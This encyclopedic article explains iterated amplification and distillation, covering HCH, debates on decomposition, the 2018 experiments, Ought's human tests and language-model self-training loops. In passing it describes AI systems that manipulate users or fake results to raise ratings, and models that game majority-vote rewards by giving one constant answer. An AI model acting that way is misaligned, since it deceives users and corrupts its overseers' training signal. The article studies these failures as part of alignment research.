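# Iterated amplification: can imitating assisted humans produce AI that exceeds humans?

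## What iterated amplification is and why it was proposed

Iterated amplification (also called iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA) is a proposed way of training an AI system on tasks that are too hard for a person to do or judge. The system learns to imitate a person who has copies of the system as assistants. As the assistants improve, the assisted person performs better, which gives the system something better to imitate. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed the idea in writings from 2016 to 2018, and in 2018 he tested it on small problems at OpenAI with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei. He hopes the method can take a system beyond human ability while preserving the human's intentions.

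### The missing training signal

Machine learning needs a training signal, a measure of how well the learner is doing. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, a program can calculate who won. A program must be trained before it can identify what a photograph shows, but people can supply the labels. Other tasks, such as setting economic policy or designing a city's transit system, are what they call "beyond human scale". No single person can do these tasks well or understand enough of the problem to judge someone else's attempt. Developers could wait to see how the transit system turns out, but they would then get each piece of feedback about ten years late.

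One way around this is to train a model to imitate experts. Such a model mostly does things that experts do, which makes it comparatively safe but also limits its ability, because its training includes no transit plan better than the experts' own. The alternative is to train the model to maximise something measurable that tends to accompany good results. Such a model can far surpass people, but it may pursue the wrong thing. Christiano and colleagues give the example of using user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system that maximises reported satisfaction hard enough may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

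In an October 2016 post, Christiano suggested improving a policy (a rule for turning inputs into outputs) step by step instead of trying to define good behaviour outright. This requires a procedure that takes a policy and produces a somewhat better one, though it can be slow and use a lot of resources. If people can find such a procedure and repeat it, they never have to write down the goal.

### The training loop

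In what follows, H is the human and A is the model in training. *Amplification* means building a slower, more capable system, Amplify(H, A), out of H and many calls to A. *Distillation* means training a fast model to reproduce what that slower system does. The scheme consists of one line, repeated:

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

Spelled out, the rounds go like this:

1. A starts out giving random answers, which H ignores. Amplify(H, A) is therefore just H, answering simple questions unaided.
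2. The developers train A to copy those answers.
3. H takes a harder question, splits it into subquestions, puts each one to a copy of A, and works out an answer from the replies.
4. The developers train A to go straight from the harder question to the answer that H reached with help.
5. H now has better assistants, and what used to be a hard question can serve as one piece of a harder one. The process returns to step 3.

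The splitting in step 3 is called *decomposition*. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the experimental paper, uses the example of defending a computer network. A person who could never oversee the whole network can still divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. They can also do the smallest pieces, such as deciding whether a line in a log file looks suspicious.

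Christiano gave a smaller example in 2016. H asks A directly whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and A replies that it does not know. H then asks how to measure solubility, and A answers that you measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. H asks how much salt dissolves in a litre, then how much sugar does, and A answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. H concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt.

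A already had both figures, but it lacked the step from "which is more soluble?" to "find two quantities and compare them", which H supplied. Distillation would then train A to give the answer about sugar directly, so H could use the next set of subquestions on a problem in which solubility is only one part. But nothing in this process checks the figures. If A had given 3,600 grams for salt, H would have drawn the opposite conclusion, and A would have been trained on it.

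Imitation does not have to stop at human level here because, after the first round, A no longer imitates a person working alone. Suppose for illustration that H consults A twice per question and that A copies perfectly. A first learns to do the work of one person. H with two such copies does the work of three people, and A learns to do that in one go. The third round gives seven, the fourth fifteen, and the tenth 1,023. With k consultations per question, a model worth N people becomes one worth 1 + kN, so the total grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Christiano and colleagues accordingly describe the hoped-for result as an approximation of an exponentially large team of copies of H. (HCH, "Humans Consulting HCH", is Christiano's name for the ideal limit, in which the copies are perfect and the consulting never ends.)

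This counts only the amount of labour, and a large team may still reason poorly. But each round needs only a modest improvement. If ten copies working together do 10% better than a single copy, A can still learn from the amplified system.

The 2018 implementation runs the steps in parallel instead of in separate rounds. It also limits how many questions H answers, because H's time would be the expensive part if H were a real person. H answers these questions with A's help, and the system records each subquestion, each reply and the final answer. A second model learns from these records to imitate H. That model and A together then answer many more questions, and A trains on the resulting pairs of question and answer. These pairs leave out the subquestions, so A can learn a different way to reach the same answer. This matters because solving a problem piece by piece is often much less efficient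 than solving it as a whole. The training questions must cover the subquestions H will want to ask as well as the questions people want answered for their own sake.

A learns H's values in the same way it learns H's knowledge. To compare two transit plans, H might ask about usefulness, cost and risk, then decide how much risk is worth how much convenience when combining the replies. A learns that judgment along with everything else. Christiano and colleagues want A to learn the goal while it is becoming competent, whereas developers usually fix the goal first and then train a capable system to maximise it.

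### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

A similar loop had already worked in Go. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a post of 19 October 2017, Christiano called DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero a proof of concept for his strategy. The program learns a function p that predicts which move it will end up choosing from a given board position, and a function v that predicts who will win. To choose a move, it runs 1,600 steps of tree search, using p and v to guide which continuations it explores. The search finds better moves than p alone. Training then adjusts p to predict the search's result without running it, which makes the next search stronger. The tree search corresponds to amplification, and training p to predict its result corresponds to distillation.

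For the real world, Christiano wanted to replace tree search with something closer to "thinking longer", in which A answers pieces of a question or works through an issue in many small steps. Searching for whatever action best serves some simple goal would bring back the problem of the wrong goal.

The analogy fails in one respect, and much of the later argument depends on it. Iterated amplification has no *outside score*, meaning a measure of success that does not depend on H or A. Go has one, because a game always ends with a winner, even between two players who move at random. The result corrects v, and through v the search, however poor the program's initial judgement. In iterated amplification, what counts as a good answer is implicit in how H divides questions and combines replies. Only the questions H can answer unaided provide a direct check, and answers to harder questions depend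 on the soundness of the steps in between. OpenAI wrote that AlphaGo Zero's method reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one from scratch. In the comments under his post, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and added that this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments.

### Imitation or reward

"Distillation" can mean two different kinds of training. In distillation by imitation, A learns to predict what Amplify(H, A) would output. In distillation by reward, A proposes outputs, Amplify(H, A) scores them, and A learns to produce outputs that score well.

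Christiano's writings move between the two. An early sketch, *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, uses approval. A weak agent that thinks for a long time oversees a slightly smarter one, which then oversees a smarter one still, until the limit is the available technology rather than the overseer. The October 2016 post, which named the improvement step "capability amplification", also used it to define a reward. So did a March 2017 post on model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward which actions to take without planning ahead in a model of the world. In that post, Christiano put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train safe, state-of-the-art model-free systems at "perhaps as high as 50%".

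The AlphaGo Zero post of October 2017 switched to imitation. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote a summary that allowed either method, as long as training stayed close to human judgements of individual actions. habryka (2018) linked to the summary on the forum LessWrong on 5 March 2018, in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*. The October 2018 paper used imitation, though Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would need a learned reward instead. In later comments, Christiano said he preferred distillation that maximises the overseer's approval.

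So the usual short description, "imitating assisted humans", fits the experiments better than it fits what Christiano expected to build. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) called the two versions imitative and approval-based amplification. Perfect imitation tends towards HCH, a tree made up entirely of humans. Perfect approval-seeking tends towards a tree in which humans alternate with models. Each model seeks the approval of a human below it in the tree, who consults earlier models trained in the same way. People often recognise a good idea that they could not have produced, so the second tree may well be more capable, but it may also fill up with bad ideas that sound convincing. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the scheme, observed in *List of resolved confusions about IDA* that the existing literature had neglected this problem with reinforcement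 learning. It is a problem of outer alignment, which is whether we would like the result if the model pursued its training objective perfectly.

Christiano did not present any version as finished. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he described himself as exploring an approach and asked for reasons to think it would run into obstacles that no repair could overcome. Researchers still list the scheme among the methods of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system (for example, in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026). Others have given up on it. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes rejects iterated amplification as a way to build an AI that does what its supervisor would approve of, but tries to rescue the idea of such an AI.

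### What has to be true

The kind of objection Christiano asked for has to refute one of three premises, which he set out most fully in the March 2017 post.

**Amplification can cross every capability level.** For any level below the best that the learning algorithm can reach, there must be some assistant A below that level for which Amplify(H, A) is above it. A level that a given procedure cannot cross from below is called an *obstruction*, and a single obstruction is enough to stall the loop permanently. Better assistants must also never make the assisted human worse.

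**Distillation keeps the gain at an acceptable cost.** The new A should be at least as capable as the amplified system or the best model the learning algorithm can produce, whichever is weaker. It should also not cost much more than an unsafe model of the same ability, or developers will be tempted to build the unsafe one. Christiano split the extra cost into the additional training that the safety methods need and the cost of calling the overseer. The second part is the number of overseer calls per call to A, multiplied by how many times more expensive the overseer is. He said he would be happy with 10% for the first part and, for the second, one call per ten thousand to an overseer a thousand times as expensive. That adds another 10%, for a total of 20%.

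A model A is *aligned* if it is trying to do what H wants. H is aligned to begin with, and Christiano argues by induction that if an aligned overseer always produces an aligned A, and H working with an aligned A always forms an aligned team, then every model in the sequence is aligned, however capable it becomes. He hopes in particular that A stays corrigible, meaning helpful and disposed to keep the user informed and in control. Each step must hold with near certainty, though. Christiano noted that a small chance of failure may grow exponentially over the rounds, in which case amplification has to make the system more reliable as well as more capable.

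## Amplification: whether many limited copies can outdo one human

The training loop works only if H with A's help does better than A alone, however good A has become. Most debate about this premise concerns an idealised version in which every copy is exact and labour is unlimited. If that version cannot do a task, the real one is unlikely to.

### HCH and the limits it sets

*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a hypothetical man, Hugh, who owns a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano first published this definition in January 2016, as the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely.

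The definition gives a single answer only if the consulting eventually stops. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, nobody does any work. If he answers what he can and otherwise asks only simpler questions, the answers return up the tree. When the consulting doesn't stop, several answers may fit the definition, including bad ones. A commenter gave the example of an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano replied that someone would have to work to rule out such answers.

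This is *weak HCH*, in which a copy receives a question, replies and disappears. In *strong HCH*, Hugh can ask the same copy a follow-up question, and messages can contain pointers, which are references to a copy or to stored data that the recipient can pass along unopened. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains why pointers matter. It comes from Ought, a research organisation that set out to test whether people can divide up reasoning in this way. If each worker has 15 minutes and must receive everything in the message, the team cannot even sort a list of a million items, because the list is too long to give to the first worker. With pointers, each worker looks at one small piece, and the team can run any computer program, with each worker carrying out one step.

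That makes the team universal in a fairly trivial sense, because workers who carry out machine instructions add nothing of their own and somebody still has to write the program. The interesting question is what the team can accomplish when its members understand what they are doing.

Christiano's October 2016 post defined terms for this question. A⁺ is the amplified version of a policy A, and the definitions cover only policies that developers can run efficiently, such as those that fit into a neural network of a given size. A policy C is *reachable* from A if A⁺ is at least as good as C, or if some intermediate policy B is reachable from A and C is reachable from B. An *obstruction* divides the policies into a lower and an upper group, where amplifying a policy in the lower group never produces one as good as any in the upper group. If C is not reachable from A, an obstruction separates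 them.

We can use HCH to look for obstructions to amplification. The first round amounts to H working alone. The next round gives a procedure that consults H and the previous system. Since that system consisted only of calls to H, the new procedure is equivalent to a larger set of calls to H. The same substitution works in every later round, and under mild assumptions the sequence approaches a limit very similar to HCH. If no arrangement of any number of copies of H can do a task, the loop cannot learn it.

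HCH is only an upper bound, since it may be able to do things that the loop never learns. The bound also holds only if distillation adds no abilities of its own, which is doubtful for distillation by reward. Christiano's intuition was that a version of HCH built on maximising a human's evaluation could probably match the full ability of the underlying learning algorithm, while a version built on prediction probably could not.

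### Theories that nobody on the team can learn

Christiano posed the best-known hard case himself. Suppose H is a person who has never learned calculus and works for only one day, and the task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity. The obvious approach needs at least one copy of H to understand general relativity, but it may be impossible to teach it to H in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, none of whom understands the theory alone, and together they would have to write individual sentences that explain it correctly. Christiano wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem."

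Christiano was nonetheless fairly optimistic. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, the user cousin_it asked what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had one day and ten questions. Christiano guessed it was about enough to go from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, though he added that most people were less hopeful. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. cousin_it answered that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people at each level would spend their day doing. Christiano did not reply in the thread.

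Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, chose a harder case in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). His agents know arithmetic, live for one day, and can learn algebra by the end of it. Together they must invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about second derivatives without computing the full table of them. Yudkowsky picked it because it has no everyday metaphor. He doubted that explaining a second derivative as acceleration, or any similar picture, would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in a design, let alone invent it. He also ruled out a trivial kind of universality, in which the agents merely operate a computer that runs some other intelligence. He compared each agent in that role to an "immortal dog" trained to push symbols around.

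Christiano proposed to settle this by experiment on simpler tasks, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. In a later exchange, he also argued that people can divide up anything they can write down formally, with one person keeping track of one constraint of a theory and another person the next. On this view, intuition is a fast way to reach conclusions that formal reasoning would reach slowly, and the team does not need to be fast. The team could replace a stroke of insight by trying a great many random proposals and checking each one, provided that it can divide up the checking.

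His critics in that exchange thought he underestimated how much a scientist has to hold in mind at once. If a newcomer needs a week to absorb the work so far and has only a week to live, the team makes no progress no matter how many newcomers it has. Christiano answered that the team could spread this knowledge over many people, and he asked for examples of knowledge that people could not spread this way. He conceded that it was an open question whether this works.

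Yudkowsky had a more general worry, which he illustrated with Go. Imagine a network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs. We train a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, continue from there, and repeat. If the original stops improving after a while, the shortcut only gets us to that plateau sooner, and the procedure can't detect the problem because it has no outside score. Christiano agreed, writing that amplification does no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He did not consider this a serious objection because he expected people, even those with little time each, to eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face.

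One explanation of Christiano's views illustrates how long "arbitrarily long" might be with Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Suppose that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 IQ points makes the work a hundred times slower. A person with an IQ of 120 would then need two billion years. HCH could provide that much labour, since three more levels on cousin_it's tree would supply three billion years of it. But the estimate assumes that more time can always make up for less ability, which is the point in dispute. It also assumes one person who remembers everything, whereas the tree consists of people who start afresh each morning. Yudkowsky granted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos would partly answer his objection, but he pointed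 out that the training scheme could not use one, because developers could never collect enough examples if each took a person a month.

Each round needs to produce only a small improvement for A to have something to learn from. Christiano and colleagues added that copies avoid some handicaps of human teams. They can work one after another on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, and they have no careers or rivalries to manage. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite these handicaps.

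This makes each round easier to believe in, but small gains are enough only if they do not die away. Suppose the first round improves A by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. Every round helps, but A never gets more than about 21% better than it was at the start. An obstruction can look like this as A approaches it, with each round still helping but by less and less.

### Knowledge that does not come in steps

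In an appendix to the October 2016 post, Christiano proves that amplification faces at least one kind of obstruction. Even infinitely many copies of a person with limited time cannot always replace one person with more time. He supposes that his brain contains a random function f. Someone reads him a string of zeros and ones, one digit per second, and at the end he can state the value of f for that string. He cannot explain how he does it, and nobody can find the value any other way. Copies of him with N seconds each can evaluate f for strings of up to N digits, but no number of them can evaluate it for a string of N + 1 digits, which a single copy with one more second could do.

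Whether this matters depends on what f does. If f is noise, the loss is harmless. If f holds details of what Christiano values, he thought the loss was tolerable, because an AI can avoid obvious disasters and leave people in control without those details, and can learn them later. The loss is a problem if f helps with something like making accurate predictions, because an AI without it might lose out to competitors that have it.

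Wei Dai gave a realistic example of the problem. A good translator's skill lies in connections between neurons that respond to whole sentences in context. If a sentence is split among people who each see only their own piece, much of that skill goes unused. Christiano's approach makes this worse, because he wanted each person to see only small inputs, to protect against inputs that might corrupt their judgement. He accepted the loss and planned to have the resulting "impoverished overseer", as he called it, train the system to relearn translation from books, recordings and human experts. The team must supply a sound way of learning from evidence, and he thought people might be able to break that into steps even if they cannot do so for translation. Dai replied that if the human contributes little more than literal-minded instructions, it is hard to see what the scheme gains over ordinary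 machine learning on the same books.

Christiano returned to the subject in a 2020 post, *Inaccessible information*. In one example, developers can train a model to predict what Alice will say, because they can compare its predictions with what she does say. To predict well, the model may have to represent what she is thinking, but developers can't train it directly to report her thoughts, because no one can check its answers. Here the hidden knowledge is in the model rather than in the human. The model acquired it by trial and error over a great deal of data, so there may never have been a chain of reasoning that H's team could retrace. Christiano feared that AI systems pursuing easily measured goals would make full use of such knowledge, while systems restricted to what people can check would fall behind.

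### Tests with people

The 2018 experiments don't help answer these questions, because a hand-written program decomposed the tasks. Ought tried decomposition with people. In one experiment, volunteers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Each had a few minutes to work in a shared document and add notes before the next person took over. According to John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who relayed a participant's account, people spent their turns trying to catch up and kept repeating one another's work. Eventually someone would ignore the document and solve the whole problem alone. An organiser agreed that groups had found it hard, but thought little could be concluded from this, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software might have caused the difficulty.

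Ought (2020) then tested an easier task, checking an argument instead of producing one. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert then used quotations to argue for the claim, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim passed only if every step did. Ought analyzed 49 claims, 24 of them true, and afterwards tuned the pass mark for each argument depth to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping at least 80% of the accepted claims true.

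| Depth | What one judge saw | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 8% | 55% |
| 1 | The claim and quotations for and against | 36% | 65% |
| 2 | One step: a subclaim with its quotations, or the main claim with its subclaims | 42% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. At depth 2 the judges accepted only one false claim, so dividing up the work did catch bad arguments. But the judges disagreed widely, and the result depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' estimates. Using the median estimate and a pass mark of 75% lowers the depth-2 accuracy to 55%. Ought also could not show that depth 2 was better than depth 1. That comparison matters most for amplification, because the scheme relies on deeper trees doing more.

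The mistakes are more informative than the scores. With one fixed setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations in its favour called the characters "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, but the clues were scattered through it, and no short quotation could show this. Ought thought larger trees and rebuttals in the critic's own words would help, but it had not tried either. Its later work used language models to break reasoning tasks into parts that are easier to perform and check.

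Wentworth thought the relay result was predictable. In a deliberately one-sided 2022 post, he called HCH an "infinite bureaucracy" and argued that companies already show how badly people divide intellectual work, even when nearly everyone means well. His example is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business wants, and a lawyer knows the law. He expects that the two will usually write a worse contract together than an owner who is also an expert in contracts, and centuries of commercial incentive have not closed the gap. He accepted that assembly lines and markets divide some problems well. But a scheme for aligning AI has to work for every problem it is given, and a single subproblem that people cannot divide may make the whole scheme fail.

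Wei Dai, who was himself sceptical of HCH, replied that economists attribute most of the waste in organisations to conflicting interests, which copies of one person would not have. Wentworth answered that in his experience of start-ups with about 20 people, coordination was difficult even though hardly anyone played politics. Ben Pace supported him with an example from his shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another but lacked a way to find out what each activity was worth to each person, so they spent hours a week negotiating rules about infection risk until they put a price on the risk.

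Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, had predicted that the relay would go badly. He had expected it to take more than 50 times as long as he would take alone on one of the harder puzzles, though he would have been more hopeful with 30 minutes per person. He still thought AI copies had advantages that no company has. Developers can work out an elaborate way of collaborating once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to teach each employee. And with two subquestions per question, 100 rounds of the loop approximate a team of 2¹⁰⁰ members. Wentworth accepted the point about shared methods, and said that proposals should then focus on those methods and test them on people. He rejected the point about size because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

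Much of Wentworth's evidence is about efficiency, which amplification doesn't need. A relay that is 50 times slower than one person is useless to a company, but it can still produce training data. The contract example also compares the pair with an ideal expert, while a round of amplification only has to beat a single copy. An owner with a lawyer presumably does better than either alone. The concern about dividing work into very small pieces still stands. One commenter with long experience of engineering teams thought ten people could design a better device than one, because they talk constantly until their understanding overlaps. He wrote that the project would collapse if they were replaced with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time, which is closer to HCH with short-lived humans.

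### Teams of AI agents

In "Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2" (November 2026), Anthropic reported that dozens of AI agents under one researcher had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It had published the proof that September. So AI agents can divide a very long argument among themselves and fit the parts together correctly. That counts against the view that the effort of coordination always cancels the gains, but it doesn't show how far one agent would have got with the same total running time.

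The project is much weaker as a test of Christiano's premise. A proof checker accepted or rejected each step regardless of what the agents believed, so a bad lemma could not spoil later work unnoticed. The training loop has no such outside check. Unlike imitations of people who live for a day, each agent also started with a great deal of advanced mathematics, so the team never had to get from arithmetic to calculus without anyone who understood calculus. Human mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents did not have to discover that a proof existed.

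Even the critics expected dividing the work to succeed in formal mathematics. A lemma specifies exactly what one worker must deliver and what another may rely on, and Wentworth said in 2022 that he was far more optimistic about mathematics than about anything touching the real world. A cleaner test would give a team of copies and a single copy the same total time on a task like judging a transit plan, and withhold any outside score from both until they had finished.

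## Distillation: whether a model can keep the gains without an outside score

Suppose H with A's help does beat A alone. The next A must learn to match that assisted performance in one step, training only on the assisted system's output, without an answer key. Christiano and colleagues ran their 2018 experiments to find out whether this kind of training is stable.

### The 2018 experiments

The experiments used five problems that a computer can solve exactly, so A's answers could be checked afterwards without using the correct answers in training. In each problem, A receives a set of facts and answers questions about them.

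| Problem | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k identical shuffles of 64 items? | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of x, given 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Find y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
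| Shortest path | How many one-way links lead from s to t in a network of 64 points? | Find the first step, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all strings matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\* add up to? | Put 0 for the first star, then 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |

H was a hand-written program. It never had access to all the facts at once, but it could look up single facts, such as where one shuffle sends an item, and these lookups were always correct. It had to query A for everything else. The calls in the table were used to train the model that imitates H.

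For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained a model directly on the correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification also learned all five problems, using about twice the computation per question and, at worst, modestly more training steps. It needed so few calls to H because H's job is simple. For example, H uses the same rule to split a question about any shuffle. The researchers expected a similar advantage on realistic tasks, although imitating a real person would take many more examples and perhaps a good language model.

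Both methods started with problems of size 8 and worked up to 64. Amplification moved to a larger size once A's answers matched the amplified system's at least 85% of the time, so even this decision didn't require knowing the correct answers.

### Permutation powering step by step

Write σ(x) for the place where one shuffle sends item x, and σᵏ(x) for where k shuffles send it. H uses two rules, one for even numbers of shuffles and one for odd:

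σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find where 13 shuffles send item 5, H asks A where six shuffles send it. If A answers 40, H asks where six shuffles send item 40, then looks up where one more shuffle sends the result.

H needs only lookups to answer questions about two or three shuffles. The amplified system soon gets these right every time, and A learns them first. H can then use A's answers to work out questions about 4 to 7 shuffles, which A learns next, followed by 8 to 15, 16 to 31, and finally 32 to 63.

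Each step up requires two correct answers from A, so errors compound. Suppose for illustration that A copies the amplified system correctly 99% of the time and that its errors are independent. A is right on 99% of questions about two or three shuffles. For 4 to 7 shuffles, the amplified system is right 98% of the time (0.99²) and A 97% (0.99³). A's accuracy falls to 93% for 8 to 15 shuffles, 86% for 16 to 31, and 73% for 32 to 63 (0.99³¹). If A copied correctly 99.9% of the time, it would be right on 97% of these longest questions.

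The measured accuracies followed this pattern, with A always trailing the amplified system and the amplified system at each depth doing slightly worse than A at the previous depth. But these losses need not be permanent, because A keeps training on the shallow questions while it learns the deep ones. Once A answers three-shuffle questions without mistakes, H's answers for six and seven shuffles improve, and A trains on the improved answers.

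Only correct answers can remain unchanged under this process. The lookups determine the answers for 2 and 3 shuffles, those answers determine the ones for 4 to 7, and so on up to 63. So although A was never given the correct answer to a whole question, its training included correct answers to the smallest questions and a correct rule for combining them.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged how much this simplifies the problem. No person took part, so the experiments don't show whether a model could learn the messier ways people would split up real-world tasks. All five problems have answers that a program can compute, but the method is meant for problems that don't. The training questions also covered the subquestions H would ask, whereas in realistic use designers would have to put together such a collection themselves.

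### When the loop has only its own opinion

Without reliable lookups and a correct rule, the loop could leave many sets of answers unchanged, including wrong ones. In Yudkowsky's example of a Go-playing network, from *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, distillation would reproduce whatever evaluations the network converged on, right or wrong, with less computation.

Christiano conceded that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* suggested that A is grounded too, because H answers without A at the bottom of the tree. The reply was that this is true when people produce the training data, but that A's simulated reasoning never produces anything like the result of a game. How much this matters depends on how often H's unaided judgement is right and whether the steps above it preserve that accuracy.

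Language models allow a partial test. In most of the experiments below, a model produces several answers to a question, selects among them by voting or by checking its own work, and trains on the selection. This is a form of amplification and distillation, but no person splits up the questions, so the results provide evidence about whether the loop can sustain itself but little about decomposition.

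### The gap between producing and checking answers

A model can learn from its own selection only if the selected answers are better than its usual ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation-verification gap. If 60% of a model's answers are correct, and 70% of those that pass its own check are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points. They then relate the gap to the improvement from one round of training:

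improvement ≥ gap − ε

Here ε is the largest difference between the trained model's accuracy and that of the selected answers, so it is the most accuracy that distillation can lose. The gap is the accuracy that amplification adds. Song and colleagues note that ε is often small for language models, so a loop is more likely to stall because the gap closes than because the model cannot copy the selected answers.

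The size of the gap depends on the task and the model. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 solved 8.8% outright, and using its own checks to select answers raised this to 25.8%. The smaller versions gained almost nothing. A model that hasn't learned a fact generally can't check an answer that depends on it, so on trivia questions checking added less than one percentage point at every size, even though the largest version answered 41% correctly.

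Song and colleagues also repeated the cycle on grade-school mathematics, using models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of every size. An obstruction can produce this pattern of shrinking gains. The models became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. One likely reason is that they failed to recognise some rare correct answers, and training on the selected answers made those even rarer.

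### Training on a majority vote

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, kept a loop going for much longer without any outside score. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical language model, answer each problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct, rewarded every attempt that agreed with it, and updated the model before the next batch. The model's accuracy on three unfamiliar sets of competition problems peaked at roughly double its starting level. For two of the three collections of training problems, this peak matched that of a model trained on the true answers.

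The third collection was harder. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept producing gains. As accuracy collapsed, the model's reward from its own votes rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guarantees a unanimous vote. Training on the easier MATH collection also led to a collapse when it continued for more than two passes through the data.

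*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from science questions. After 846 steps, a model trained on its own votes correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a problem about a spinning wheel. Every attempt gave 0, so they all earned the full reward.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

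- They stopped training at the peak, which they located using a small set of problems with known answers. This brings an outside score back in.
- They trained only on the third of the problems that were easiest for the model. The share of attempts that agreed could identify these, so this needed no known answers.
- They took all the votes from the original model instead of the current one.

The last remedy, using votes from the original model, amounts to a single round of amplification, yet it worked about as well as using votes that the researchers kept updating. So most of the doubling may have come from learning what the original model could already do by voting, with little of the compounding that iterated amplification relies on. Christiano anticipated part of the problem in 2017, when he warned that a model helping to set its own reward can settle into a bad equilibrium. He suggested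 sometimes consulting an older version of the model.

### Why wrong votes can still teach

Models rewarded for giving their own most common answer can learn to solve problems on which their first vote was wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a case in which training without an answer key raised a model's majority-vote accuracy on a standard mathematics test from 66.4% to 85.2%. The model's average single answer became more accurate than its original majority vote, so A overtook the amplified system whose votes it was first trained on. This is puzzling because *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, rewarding the most common answer pushes its probability towards 1, whether or not it is correct.

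Their explanation is that a model learns from many problems at once. In practical batches, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem comes from that problem's own label, and the rest comes from the other problems. Wilson and colleagues found that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of 76 problems where a model had voted for the wrong answer.

This works when the errors are unrelated. Correct labels push the model in a common direction, so their total effect grows in proportion to the number of problems in the batch. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so their total effect grows only with the square root of that number. With four times as many problems, the errors matter half as much. Wilson and colleagues reversed 30% of the correct labels at random, and the direction of the update did not change. When they reversed the same share by a fixed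 rule, penalising the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the update no longer kept that direction. A larger batch does not help with such errors, because their effect grows as fast as that of the correct labels.

For iterated amplification, this suggests that distillation can average out A's occasional slips but will preserve H's consistent mistakes. If H always forgets to ask about maintenance costs, the answers about every transit plan will be wrong in the same direction, and training on more plans won't fix that. Even without such a mistake, the equivalence holds only for each individual update. Wilson and colleagues found that, over a whole training run, true answers still led to higher majority-vote accuracy on new problems.

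*Co-rewarding* (2025) offers some hope that a loop can be stable without an outside score. Three Qwen models declined sharply when trained on majority votes, but their voting accuracy stayed stable when training also used rephrased versions of each question.

### Loops with outside feedback

Researchers often call a system self-improving even when something outside the model checks its work. The definition in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) explicitly allows outside verifiers. The success of such a system doesn't show that iterated amplification could work without an outside verifier.

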